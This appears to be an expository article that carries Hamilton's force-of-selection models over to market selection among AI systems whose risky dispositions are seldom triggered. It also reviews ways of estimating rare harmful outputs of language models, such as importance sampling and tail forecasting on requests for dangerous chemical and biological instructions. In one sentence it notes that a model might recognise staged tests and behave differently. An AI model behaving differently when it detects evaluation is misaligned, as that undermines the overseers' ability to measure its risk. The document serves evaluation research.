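# Force-of-selection models for rarely triggered AI behaviors

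## How natural selection weakens for effects that come late or seldom

Force-of-selection models measure how strongly selection acts on a trait, depending on when and how often the trait has its effect. Biologists built the first ones to explain why animals age. The reasoning carries over in outline to AI systems, because people choose among them and the chosen systems spread at the expense of the rest. An AI system may have a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, and some of those situations arise perhaps once in ten years. It is far from obvious that market choice can weed out a bad disposition of that kind. No published work appears to give a formula for the AI case, so the market version is built from known parts of the biological models.

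Natural selection acts on differences in how many offspring organisms leave. The selection coefficient of a genetic variant is the proportional difference it makes to its carriers' reproductive success, usually per generation. If a variant reduces reproductive success by 1%, its carriers leave on average 99 offspring for every 100 that others leave. Chance also affects which carriers breed, so a variant's frequency fluctuates randomly from generation to generation, a process called genetic drift. Drift is stronger in small populations. By a common rule of thumb, it outweighs selection when the selection coefficient is much smaller than one divided by the effective population size (the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift). For an effective size of 10,000, this threshold is about 0.01%. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so where selection is too weak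 to remove them, harmful variants build up over the generations, which is known as mutation accumulation.

### From Huntington's disease to Hamilton's formula

In 1941, J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, drew attention to Huntington's disease, which is lethal and can be caused by a single copy of the gene. Selection should therefore keep it very rare, yet it is more common than many other genetic diseases. Haldane's explanation, as Rauser, Mueller and colleagues recount in *Evolution of Aging and Late Life* (2009), was that symptoms don't appear until middle age, when most carriers have already had their children. Giaimo (2021), in *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, quotes his general statement that "there is no selection against genes which act after the reproductive period".

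The zoologist Peter Medawar extended the point in 1952 to animals that are still breeding. He imagined a stock of test tubes that break at random while new ones come in. Old tubes are as sturdy as new ones, but there are always few of them, so a defect that appears only in old tubes affects a small part of the stock. Selection would likewise act only weakly against genes that harm only old animals, and ageing could result as those genes build up.

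William Hamilton put the argument into mathematics in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection* (1966). He measured fitness by r, the rate at which a population with fixed birth and death rates grows once its age structure has settled. Two schedules determine r. Survival l(x) is the fraction of newborns still alive at age x, and m(x) is the number of births to an individual of age x. Together they fix r through the condition

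Σ exp(−rx) l(x) m(x) = 1, summed over all ages x.

The factor exp(−rx) enters because a later birth adds a smaller share to a population that has grown in the meantime.

Suppose now that a mutation raises survival at age a by a small proportion ε. Every l(x) beyond a rises by the same proportion, so the sum gains ε times the part of it that lies beyond a. The growth rate must then rise until the sum is back at 1. A small increase δ in r lowers the sum by δ times the generation time G, which is the average age of parents when their offspring arrive. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives Hamilton's result:

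effect on r per unit of ε = (1/G) × Σ exp(−rx) l(x) m(x), summed over all ages x after a.

Since the full sum is 1, the partial sum is the share of a newborn's expected reproduction, discounted for population growth, that still lies ahead at age a. In *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007) describe how this share stays at 1 until reproduction begins, falls throughout the reproductive years and is zero after the last birth.

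In a hypothetical species, 80% of individuals survive each year, whatever their age, and the birth rate is constant from age one. The population holds steady if each individual produces a quarter of an offspring a year (counting one sex only), and the generation time is then five years. The partial sum at age a is 0.8^a, so an effect at age ten has 11% of the weight it has at birth. A mutation that cuts survival by 1% in the first year of life has a selection coefficient of 1%. The same cut at age ten has a coefficient of about 0.11%. From about age 21 the coefficient is below 0.01%, and drift outweighs selection in a population of effective size 10,000. If the population instead grows at r = 0.1, about 10% a year, the weight at age ten drops to 4%.

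Once drift is stronger than selection, it hardly matters how much later an effect comes. Rose and colleagues use this to explain why death rates in large laboratory populations of flies stop climbing at advanced ages. In their simulations, the force of selection keeps falling exponentially, but it is already weaker than drift, so selection cannot act on any difference between the genetic effects on one very late age and those on the next.

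When selection weakens with age, it can actively spread a harmful gene, whereas under mutation accumulation it only fails to remove one. The biologist George Williams argued in 1957 that some genes help early in life and do damage later, a pattern geneticists call antagonistic pleiotropy. In the worked example, a gene that raises first-year survival by 1% will spread even if it lowers survival at age ten by 8%, because the later loss counts for about a ninth as much.

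### What makes the weight fall

The weight of an age follows its share of the whole population, which is proportional to exp(−ra) l(a). Births shape that share as much as deaths do. New births keep adding to the youngest class, so older classes stay relatively small even if nobody dies. Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch (2015), in *'Extrinsic mortality' does not drive the evolution of senescence*, argue against the usual textbook explanation, illustrated by Medawar's test tubes, that late effects count for little because few individuals live to undergo them.

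The worked example supports them. Removing death while keeping births at a quarter of an offspring a year makes the population grow by 25% a year and leaves the weight of an effect at age ten exactly the same.

| Weight of an effect, relative to birth | 20% die each year, 0.25 births, no growth | 20% die each year, 0.38 births, r = 0.1 | No deaths, 0.25 births, r = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5 | 33% | 20% | 33% |
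| Age 10 | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Age 20 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

A death rate that is the same at all ages lowers survival and growth together, and the two changes cancel. The figure fell from 11% to 4% because growth at r = 0.1 requires a higher birth rate when survival stays at 80%. Growth can therefore produce a discount on late effects without any attrition. In a population that is shrinking fast, selection on fertility can instead strengthen with age for a while because, as Rauser and colleagues point out, two offspring born when 60 individuals remain are a larger share of the population than two born when there were 600.

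### Baudisch's objection

Hamilton's formula applies to mutations that change survival at some age by a given proportion. Baudisch (2005), in *Hamilton's indicators of the force of selection*, pointed out that a mutation's effect can be described in other ways, some of which yield indicators that rise with age. For example, a mutation might multiply the death rate at a given age by 1.1. Its weight is then Hamilton's weight times the death rate at that age, because raising a high death rate by a tenth causes more deaths than raising a low one by a tenth. If the remaining share of reproduction has fallen to 11% by a later age but the death rate has risen tenfold, a mutation acting at that age counts for slightly more than one acting early. Hamilton's conclusion that ageing is inevitable for any organism that breeds repeatedly therefore does not follow.

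Rauser and colleagues reply that Hamilton's sums repeatedly appear in the equations of explicit genetic models that follow a variant through an age-structured population, and that nobody has equivalent results for the other measures. This is a good reason to keep Hamilton's formula, but it leaves open whether real mutations add to the death rate or multiply it. Baudisch had partly anticipated the reply. She found that when mutation and selection balance, the choice of description cancels out to a linear approximation, but she objects that this approximation fails at exactly the ages where mutation accumulation would matter.

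Much still holds despite the objection. In *Further Challenges*, a chapter of her later book, she notes that all the indicators fall to zero when reproduction ceases, and that her alternative can rise only where the death rate is rising. Selection still acts more weakly against a harm of fixed size the later it occurs. If the harm grows with age, however, the strength of selection depends on both that growth and the discount for lateness.

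The same chapter contains a second warning, which may be more useful for the market case. Hamilton calculated the pressure of selection but gave much less thought to the response, which depends on the available variation. Weak selection lets a harmful trait persist, but something else has to produce the trait. Mutation accumulation requires a supply of mutations that do damage only late in life. The evidence for these in fruit flies is mixed. An experiment with inbred lines found little sign of them, while one with outbred lines found clear evidence after 10 and 20 generations that had faded by generation 30. In some corals, death rates fall as the colony grows older and larger. However, Rose and colleagues point to experiments in which breeders sped up or slowed down ageing by altering the forces of selection. On balance, the weakening of selection with age is better supported than the claim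 that accumulated mutations are the main cause of ageing.

### Rarity

Hamilton's formula discounts an effect for the age at which it occurs but not for its rarity, because it assumes that every carrier who reaches that age experiences the effect. An effect can be rare without being late. For example, an event that happens on average once in ten years is as likely in the first year as in the tenth.

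The theory of conditional expression covers effects that come seldom. A gene is conditionally expressed if every individual carries it and passes it on but only some use it, for example because only some meet the cold or the parasite it responds to. *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression* (Van Dyken and Wade, 2010) showed that selection on such a gene weakens as the fraction of individuals expressing it falls. Harmful mutations then accumulate, and beneficial ones have trouble spreading. In the simplest case, only one sex expresses the gene and selection on it is half as effective, as Barker, Demuth and Wade observe in *Maternal Expression Relaxes Constraint on Innovation of the Anterior Determinant, bicoid* (2005).

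To a first approximation, a mutation's average effect on fitness is its effect when the gene is used, multiplied by the share of carriers that use the gene. Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, write an organism's total fitness as a sum of the fitness associated with each form of a trait, weighted by how often that form appears. If one carrier in a hundred uses a gene, a mutation that reduces fitness by 1% when the gene is in use therefore reduces it by 0.01% on average. The same mutation's effect was reduced to about that figure when it came late, at age 21.

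Van Dyken and Wade found that selection on the gene is roughly the same whether a few individuals use it in every generation or the whole population uses it once in many generations, and they used simulations to find where this approximation fails. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* (2019), a genetic study of a social microbe, describes selection in the second pattern as "diluted by generations of inactivity".

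The dilution is only a multiplication, so a large enough effect can offset it. The strength of selection therefore depends on the size of the effect as well as its frequency. Suppose the rare condition halves a carrier's offspring instead of reducing them by 1%. If one carrier in a hundred meets the condition, the average reduction is 0.5%, fifty times the drift line for a population of effective size 10,000, and selection easily removes the gene. Baudisch makes a related point about droughts and other hard periods. If only individuals that can hold out for a long time reproduce at all, one such period can purge the late-acting mutations that built up in easier years.

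Selection on other traits may also help preserve a rarely used trait. Wang and DuBose simulated populations of 1,000 in which no individual expressed a conditional trait for fifty generations. When the trait had its own components, its fitness deteriorated rapidly. When it shared components with traits in everyday use, selection on those traits kept the shared components near their best values, and even modest sharing slowed the rare trait's decay. This protection did not last when the degree of sharing could evolve, because the rare trait readily became separate from the everyday ones and decayed faster. These simulations, reported in a preprint, show what can happen under the model's assumptions, but not how often real traits share enough components to benefit.

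When an effect is both late and rare, the two reductions multiply. In the worked example without growth, a harm that affects one carrier in a hundred at age ten has 0.01 × 0.11, or about 0.1%, of the weight of the same harm affecting every carrier at birth. The market model likewise multiplies how often the situation arises by an exponential discount for the years before the people choosing among AI systems learn of a failure.

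## Writing down the market model

In a market for AI, a running copy, meaning one instance of a system working for one user, corresponds to an organism, and a disposition corresponds to a gene variant. A copy "reproduces" when someone adopts the system or renews a subscription to it. The chooser is the person or body that makes this decision: a user, a firm buying software, or a developer deciding what to release. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists selection by the people who deploy and use AI agents among the pressures that can lead to undesirable behaviour.

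| Biology | Market | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | Running copy | Copies are cheap, and one purchase can start thousands |
| Gene variant | Disposition | An update can change it in every copy at once |
| Reproduction | Adoption and renewal | A chooser decides, on whatever evidence there is |
| Share of carriers that use the gene | Trigger frequency | One user can meet the situation several times |
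| Age at which the effect comes | Years until choosers know of a failure | The clock starts at the failure, not at birth |

Age has the least exact counterpart in the market model. A harmful gene lowers an animal's number of offspring whether or not other animals notice, but a bad disposition loses an AI system no customers until someone choosing a system foresees a failure or hears of one. The delay in Hamilton's formula is between birth and the gene's effect, while the delay in the market is between the effect and the response of the people choosing.

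Reproduction also works differently. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can easily duplicate an AI system and spread its training costs over millions of instances. The supply of copies therefore hardly limits how fast a system can spread, but the speed at which choosers change their minds does. For this reason, the model tracks each system's share of choosers.

### Two systems and their market shares

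Suppose the market offers two AI systems that manage computer files and differ in only one disposition. When an instruction would permanently destroy records, the safe system stops and asks, while the risky one may go ahead. Answering the safe system's questions takes users a little time in ordinary work, so the risky system has an everyday advantage, b. The opposing term is the selection strength, s, which is the yearly cost that choosers count against the risky disposition. Both b and s are fractions of the service's yearly value. If b is 0.02, the risky system is 2% more valuable in ordinary use.

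Let x be the share of choosers who use the safe system. From time to time a chooser compares results with another chooser at random and, if the other is doing better, switches at a rate proportional to the difference. A user of the risky system meets a user of the safe one with probability x. If s is larger than b, the yearly flow towards the safe system is therefore (1 − x) × x × β(s − b). The switching sensitivity β measures how fast market shares respond to a difference in value, per year. If b is larger, the flow runs the other way at the corresponding rate. In both cases

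dx/dt = β x(1 − x)(s − b).

This is the replicator equation, the central equation of evolutionary game theory, and *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024) derives it from the same copying rule. Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) turns the left side into the rate of change of the log ratio of safe to risky market share:

d/dt ln[x/(1 − x)] = β(s − b).

The sign of s − b determines which system gains market share, but the change can be very slow. If β is 2 per year and s exceeds b by 0.01, the ratio of safe to risky users grows by 2% a year, and the safe system needs about 110 years to go from half the market to nine-tenths. If s exceeds b by 0.1, it needs about 11 years.

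Rare losses are a difficult case for the copying rule because, in a given year, most users of the risky system have had no failure and are slightly better off than users of the safe one, while a few have had a large loss. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, showed that in a large population the equation holds even if people compare only their latest payoffs, provided that the chance of copying is proportional to the difference. A 1% chance of losing 100 then drives users away as fast as a certain loss of 1. But the chance of copying cannot exceed one, so the largest possible difference limits the chance of copying per unit of difference. If a failure can cause a loss worth twenty years of service and users review their choice once a year, β can be at most 0.05 per year.

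The chance of copying may instead follow an S-shaped curve, which levels off for large differences in payoff. The usual version is the Fermi rule, under which someone copies a peer who is ahead by d with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). If the risky system always lowers its users' payoffs by 1, they copy users of the safe system 73% of the time and users of the safe system copy them 27% of the time, a net flow of 46% towards the safe system. If only one user in a hundred suffers a loss, but that loss is 100, the average loss is the same but the net flow is 1%, so the pressure is 46 times weaker. Fontanari notes that a nonlinear rule like this one does not lead to the replicator equation. However, the curve is nearly straight for small differences, and *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) does obtain the equation from a Fermi rule.

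The model therefore fits best when choosers rely on pooled evidence, such as incident reports from many users. The average results of the two systems then differ only by s − b, which is small. Proportional copying is still an assumption. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), which applies the rule to political behaviour, notes that none of the studies it relies on tests the rule.

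### A simulation with 512 users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation close to this set-up. Each of 512 simulated users had an assistant built on one of three language models and instructed to act either selfishly or for the group. The models had written strategies in advance, first in words and then as code. The assistants played 20-round games about shared resources and common efforts, in which one player can gain by contributing less or taking more, but everyone loses if too many do so.

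After every user had played four games, each looked at one random peer and used the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy that peer's model and instruction. Users could learn roughly how well a peer had done but not what strategy the peer's assistant followed, which even the person running the assistant typically can't see.

The selfish instruction took over when the games had 64 players. After 2,000 rounds of copying, only 9% to 19% of users still had the group-minded instruction, depending on the game, and the total payoff was 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible to the best. With four players per game, 18% to 56% of users still had the group-minded instruction, and the total payoff was 57% to 91% of the way to the best. In a large group, a selfish strategy benefits the user who runs it, while most of the damage falls on others. The market model represents this with the chooser's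 share k, the fraction of a loss that the chooser bears.

Because the simulation scaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, the probability of copying stayed between 27% and 73%, where the Fermi curve is almost straight. The replicator equation should therefore be a fair approximation. The simulation may not reflect how people really choose AI systems, however, because Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty and switching costs. They describe where selection pushes the population but don't predict how fast. The strategies showed their effects within 20 rounds, and payoffs were visible immediately, so the simulation does not test what happens when a behaviour is rare or its consequences become known years later.

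*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) also lets successful strategies spread by copying, but its developers can switch between safe and unsafe products, and its users can pay to check what they are getting. Safe systems became widely adopted only if the penalties for unsafe ones exceeded the extra cost of safety and users could still afford to check at least occasionally. A user who checks every time discovers an unsafe system after one round and stops using it. Checking is less effective against a disposition that appears once in ten years, because the risky system behaves exactly like the safe one in nearly every round.

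### The yearly cost of a rare failure

The selection strength can now be built up from things one could in principle measure. The trigger frequency f is how often the situation arises, per user per year. The failure probability q is the chance that the risky system then behaves badly, so each user has on average fq failures a year. (If the safe system sometimes fails too, q is the difference between the two probabilities.)

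The loss L is the total harm from one failure, measured in years of the service's value to the chooser. If L is 3, a failure does as much harm as the service does good in three years. The product fqL is measured in years of value per year of use, so it is a plain fraction like b. The chooser bears only the share k of the harm, so the chooser's part of fqL is fqkL.

The revelation delay T is the number of years from a failure to the moment choosers know of it and can trace it to the system. Two yearly rates reduce the weight of the failure in the meantime. The discount rate ρ is the rate at which a later cost loses weight, and the replacement rate h is the rate at which the link between a system and the blame for its failures breaks. The complete formula is

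s = f q k L exp(−(ρ + h)T).

The values below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| Factor | Unit | Assumed value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | situations per user per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| q | none | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| L | years of the service's value | 1 | 0.1 |
| k | none | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| exp(−(ρ + h)T), with ρ + h = 0.25 per year and T = 2 years | none | 0.61 | 0.036 |

Although the risky system has an everyday advantage of 0.02, the safe system gains market share. If failures took five years to come to light, s would be 0.017 and the risky system would gain instead. The change happens when failures take about 4.4 years to come to light.

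### Why the delay goes into an exponent

The exponential factor reduces fqkL as the delay grows. Multiplying fqkL by the discount rate and the delay instead would keep the units consistent, since a yearly rate times a number of years is a plain number. But the strength of selection would then be zero for a failure that everyone heard of immediately, and it would double if the delay doubled. When (ρ + h)T is small, the exponential factor is close to 1 − (ρ + h)T, so the product of the rate and the delay does appear, but it is subtracted from 1.

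The discount is exponential because a future cost loses the same small fraction of its remaining weight in each short interval, which leaves exp(−ρT) after T years. If the link to blame breaks at a constant rate h, it is still intact after T years with probability exp(−hT). Multiplying the two factors gives exp(−(ρ + h)T). Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, shows more generally that a known, constant risk of losing a reward justifies exponential discounting. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) likewise treat doubt about whether a payoff will arrive as a discount on top of ordinary impatience.

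Economists studying reputation derived a similar form. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, Shapiro (1980) modelled sellers who can cut quality and profit until buyers find out. When buyers learn of quality n periods late, sellers maintain it only if an improvement raises the price by (1 + r)^n times the added production cost, where r is the interest rate per period. At 10% interest and a five-period lag, this factor is 1.61. If buyers instead miss the true quality nine times in ten, as they might with safety features, the interest rate has ten times its usual effect. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), Shapiro concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality after a delay.

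An exponential is exact only if the rates are constant and known. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares discounting in biology, economics and machine learning, shows that when the possible hazard rates are widely spread, the effective rate falls as the delay grows. In one standard case, the discount factor becomes 1/(1 + mT), where m is the average rate and T is the delay. For an average rate of 0.25 per year and a delay of ten years, the factor is 0.29, compared with 0.08 for the exponential. If nobody is sure how quickly blame fades, the exponential formula may understate selection after long delays.

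Harm can also build up while a failure goes unnoticed, as when a fault keeps corrupting records. L is the total harm, so it includes any such growth. If the harm grows at a rate above ρ + h, a longer delay strengthens selection. Baudisch similarly found that a harm that grows with age can outweigh Hamilton's discount.

### The wait for the first trigger

A situation that arises once in ten years may not arise for a long time, and one might want to add that wait to T. The trigger frequency already accounts for it, however. Suppose a chooser expects to use the risky system indefinitely and failures occur at random at the rate fq. A failure t years from now comes to light at t + T, and the chance that blame still reaches the system is exp(−hT). Adding up the discounted losses over the whole future gives

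∫ f q k L exp(−ρ(t + T)) exp(−hT) dt = f q k L exp(−(ρ + h)T) / ρ, with t running from 0 to infinity.

A steady yearly cost s over the same future has a present value of s/ρ. Setting the two present values equal gives the formula for s, with T measured from the failure. The everyday advantage has a present value of b/ρ, so discounting over the period of use cancels when s and b are compared. It also cancels for a contract with a fixed end.

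Adding up the failures one at a time gives the same result. If fq and ρ are both 0.1 per year, the first failure comes after ten years on average and has a discounted weight of one half. The next has a weight of a quarter, the one after that an eighth, and so on. The weights sum to 1, which equals fq/ρ. Adding the ten-year wait to T would multiply this total by 0.37, penalising rarity twice.

### Foreseeing and reacting choosers

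The integral describes a chooser who foresees losses, perhaps because tests have revealed how the system behaves in the rare situation. For this chooser, ρ is impatience, such as the yearly return that a firm requires on its money. For a user who will bear the harm whether or not anyone traces it, h is zero and the delay ends when the harm is felt. A developer that stands to lose customers is affected only if those customers connect the failure with its system, so h applies.

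Other choosers learn of the risk only when failures become public, and then they leave. They never weigh a future loss, so impatience doesn't affect them, but growth in the number of users can have the same effect. Failures that become public today happened T years ago, when fewer people used the system. If the number of users grows at a rate g, the number of known failures per current user is multiplied by exp(−gT), so g takes the place of ρ. For example, if the number of users doubles every year and failures take three years to become public, the factor is one-eighth.

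Miękisz and Bodnar (2021), in *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays*, found this discount in a population whose offspring arrive some time after their parents compete. A payoff that takes τ years to produce offspring has a weight of exp(−λτ), where λ is the population's growth rate. The r in Hamilton's formula is also a growth rate of this kind and has nothing to do with impatience, though the two are easy to confuse because the mathematics is the same. Collins, in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, quotes the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 compared a birth to the loan of a life, which the child repays by having offspring. The population's growth rate is then the interest rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the loan.

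Real markets seldom grow at a constant rate. *Instant cost and delayed reward* (Argasinski, Rudnicki and Szczelina, 2026, work in progress) multiplies delayed births by the ratio of the past population to the present one. The corresponding factor here is the number of users T years ago divided by the number today. In a shrinking market this factor is greater than one, so old failures get more weight.

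Reacting choosers can avoid this discount if they divide old failures by the number of users at the time. They then learn the true failure rate, though late, and ρ is zero. Before the first failures become public, they have no evidence and s is effectively zero, so the formula describes a market in which news of failures is already arriving steadily. If some choosers foresee failures and others react to them, s is the average over the two groups, as long as both switch equally readily. Adding impatience and growth for the same chooser would discount the loss twice.

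### When a new version breaks the link

Developers often replace their systems, but this does not by itself weaken selection. Suppose a developer releases a new version every year under the same name, each version has the same disposition, and choosers judge each version by the record of that name. A failure that takes three years to surface then counts in full against the current version, because the successors have inherited both the disposition and the reputation. So h is zero.

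The replacement rate, h, is positive if a successor keeps the disposition but starts with a clean record, perhaps under a new name or because choosers believe the fault is gone. The link between disposition and reputation also breaks if the successor keeps the bad reputation but has lost the disposition. If such breaks happen once every two years on average, h is 0.5 per year, and only 22% of failures that surface after three years still count against the disposition. A replacement before any failure does not affect h, because there is no blame to lose yet. Biology has no counterpart to a fresh reputation, since a descendant that inherits a harmful gene also inherits its effect on reproduction.

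### What the model assumes

The formula and the replicator equation together rest on several assumptions.

- Both s and b are small, so that copying stays close to proportional. A loss so large that the chooser could not bear it, or would give up AI services altogether, does not fit.
- Users' failures are independent of one another, which in a large market produces a steady stream of them at the rate fq. Faults that strike every copy at once need a separate correction.
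- The systems differ in one disposition only, and its effects stay constant over time. The equation covers how choosers sort the systems on offer and leaves out how developers shape them before release.
- A safe alternative is still on sale. In the replicator equation a share of zero stays at zero, so copying cannot bring back a system that has disappeared. Recovery from a small share is slow as well: with the values in the table, an everyday advantage of 0.02 and β at 2 per year, the safe system would need about 144 years to grow from 1% of the market to half.
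- The market survives the failure. Reacting choosers can punish a system only if they are still there to choose another one, so they exert no selection against a failure that ends the market. Foreseeing choosers could in principle count such a loss in advance, but they would have to put a finite value on L.

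## Estimating how often the situation arises

The trigger frequency f depends on the world, so it may be possible to estimate it from records that predate the AI system. Estimating the failure probability q requires observing the system in use or in tests. How much anyone can learn about f or q depends on whether the situation is rare for each user or rare worldwide.

### Rare for each user or rare for the world

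Suppose that ten million people use the risky file manager, and that each of them gives an instruction that would destroy records once in ten years on average. The trigger frequency for each user is 0.1 per year, but across all users the situation arises a million times a year, or about 2,700 times a day. Now suppose instead that the situation arises only in a worldwide crisis that affects every user at once and happens once in ten years on average. The trigger frequency for each user is still 0.1, but the chance of a crisis in any one year is only 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. If a version stays in service for two years, there is an 82% chance that no crisis happens in that time.

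| Ten million users, q = 0.2 | Once a decade for each user | Once a decade worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per user per year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Failures in most years | about 200,000 | none |
| Average failures in a year with one crisis | not applicable | 2 million |
| Chance of a year without the situation | practically zero | 90.5% |

If the other factors in the formula are the same, each chooser's average yearly loss is the same in both columns, and choosers who foresee the losses should weigh them equally. Choosers who react only to public failures see evidence regularly in one column, but in the other they see none until a crisis occurs, which takes ten years on average.

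Individual users learn little from their own experience, even when the situation is rare only for each user. After ten years with the risky system, 82% of users have had no failure. But a thousand users who share their reports have about 20 failures a year between them, and the first usually comes within weeks. Sharing reports does not shorten the wait for a worldwide crisis, because all the users are waiting for the same event.

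### What a record without failures can show

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of an event that has not yet been observed. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n, or roughly exp(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If n trials produce no failures, the rate is therefore below 3/n with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

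To show that failures happen less than once a decade per user, we need 30 user-years without a failure. Ten million users accumulate that much use in under two minutes. Showing the same limit for a worldwide event requires 30 calendar years, which is longer than any current AI service has existed. These figures assume that someone notices every failure. If users notice only one in ten, the requirement rises from 30 user-years to 300.

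A bound of 0.1 failures a year may still be too loose to show which system will gain market share. In the worked example, the risky system's everyday advantage b was 0.02. If the chooser loses one year of the service's value with each failure, and each failure is discovered immediately, s equals fq. Choosers then need 150 failure-free user-years before they can be 95% confident that s is below b.

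For worldwide events, researchers can estimate f from history, including crises that occurred before anyone used AI. But there are few cases, so the estimate is imprecise. If records show three comparable crises in the past 30 years, the best estimate of f is 0.1 per year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.29. Because s is proportional to f, the highest plausible value of s is about fourteen times the lowest, even if every other factor is known exactly.

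*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining separate upper bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose that the situation has not arisen in 30 user-years and that the system has passed all 30 staged tests. The rule of three puts both f and q below 0.1, which suggests that fq is below 0.01. But the chance of both clean records is about exp(−30f − 30q), which stays above 5% only if f + q is below 0.1. Under that condition, fq is at most 0.0025, a quarter of the first bound.

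### Estimating the failure probability

Staging a rare situation is much quicker than waiting for it. If f is 0.1 and the system handles 200 independent staged cases without failing, q is below 0.015 and fq is below 0.0015. Reaching that bound from ordinary use would take 2,000 failure-free user-years. The staged cases must resemble the real situation closely enough for the system to behave the same way in both, which is doubtful if it recognizes the staged cases as tests.

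Test prompts must also differ in more than wording, though wording also matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the system being tested. The rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand under the worst rewording. An estimate of q from a single phrasing can therefore be off by several orders of magnitude.

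One answer per case also gives little information about a small q. When Angell and colleagues took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, they got at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests. To avoid drawing so many, they altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

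Work on such methods for language models goes back at least to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton posed the general problem of estimating how often a model's output has some property, given a precise distribution of inputs, when the probability is too small for random sampling. A random sample that contains no cases gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is one in ten billion or far smaller. Their test cases were single words or word fragments that very small models produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the estimates against some four billion random samples.

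Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produced the rare output, did best. The alternative was to fit a distribution to the model's internal values and estimate the probability from its tail. This needs no example of the failure, but it relies on the fitted distribution having the right shape. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that searches often find no inputs that produce the rarest outputs and so give an estimate of zero, while the best of the fitted-distribution methods tends to overestimate. They split the rare event into a chain of less rare ones, so that a probability of one in a thousand becomes three successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Whether their method beat the older ones depended on how heavily they penalized underestimates. In the market model, an estimate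 of zero is a particularly bad error because it sets s to zero, however large the loss.

Parulekar and Liu also used small models, but the splitting technique already works on commercial ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a version of it to estimate the probability of excessively long output from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used only the models' answers and needed as few as 200 evaluations. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

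Anyone choosing between systems mainly needs to know how q differs between them, and it can differ substantially even among very reliable ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that estimated failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4 among models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy.

The precision needed in estimating q depends on the size of the loss. With f at 0.1 and q at one in 10,000, the chooser's loss from a failure would have to equal 2,000 years of the service's value to offset an everyday advantage of 0.02, even without any delay. For moderate losses, a few hundred well-chosen tests are enough to show whether q matters. The more elaborate methods matter for very large losses, where the model's assumptions are weakest. None of these methods estimates f, because they all take the distribution of inputs as given.

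### Extrapolating from the worst test cases

Developers can only stage situations they have thought of. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a sample of queries that had produced no failures to forecast failures among a much larger number of queries. They started from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that the model almost always refuses can have a measurable p.

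Jones and colleagues converted each query's p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores follow a regular pattern. When the researchers plotted the logarithm of the share of queries exceeding a given score against that score, the upper end was often close to a straight line. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to rarer queries.

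On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor. That factor is two in the hypothetical example below, where the first two rows come from a test set of 1,000 queries.

| Query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| Worst in 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Worst in 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| Worst in 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

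In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

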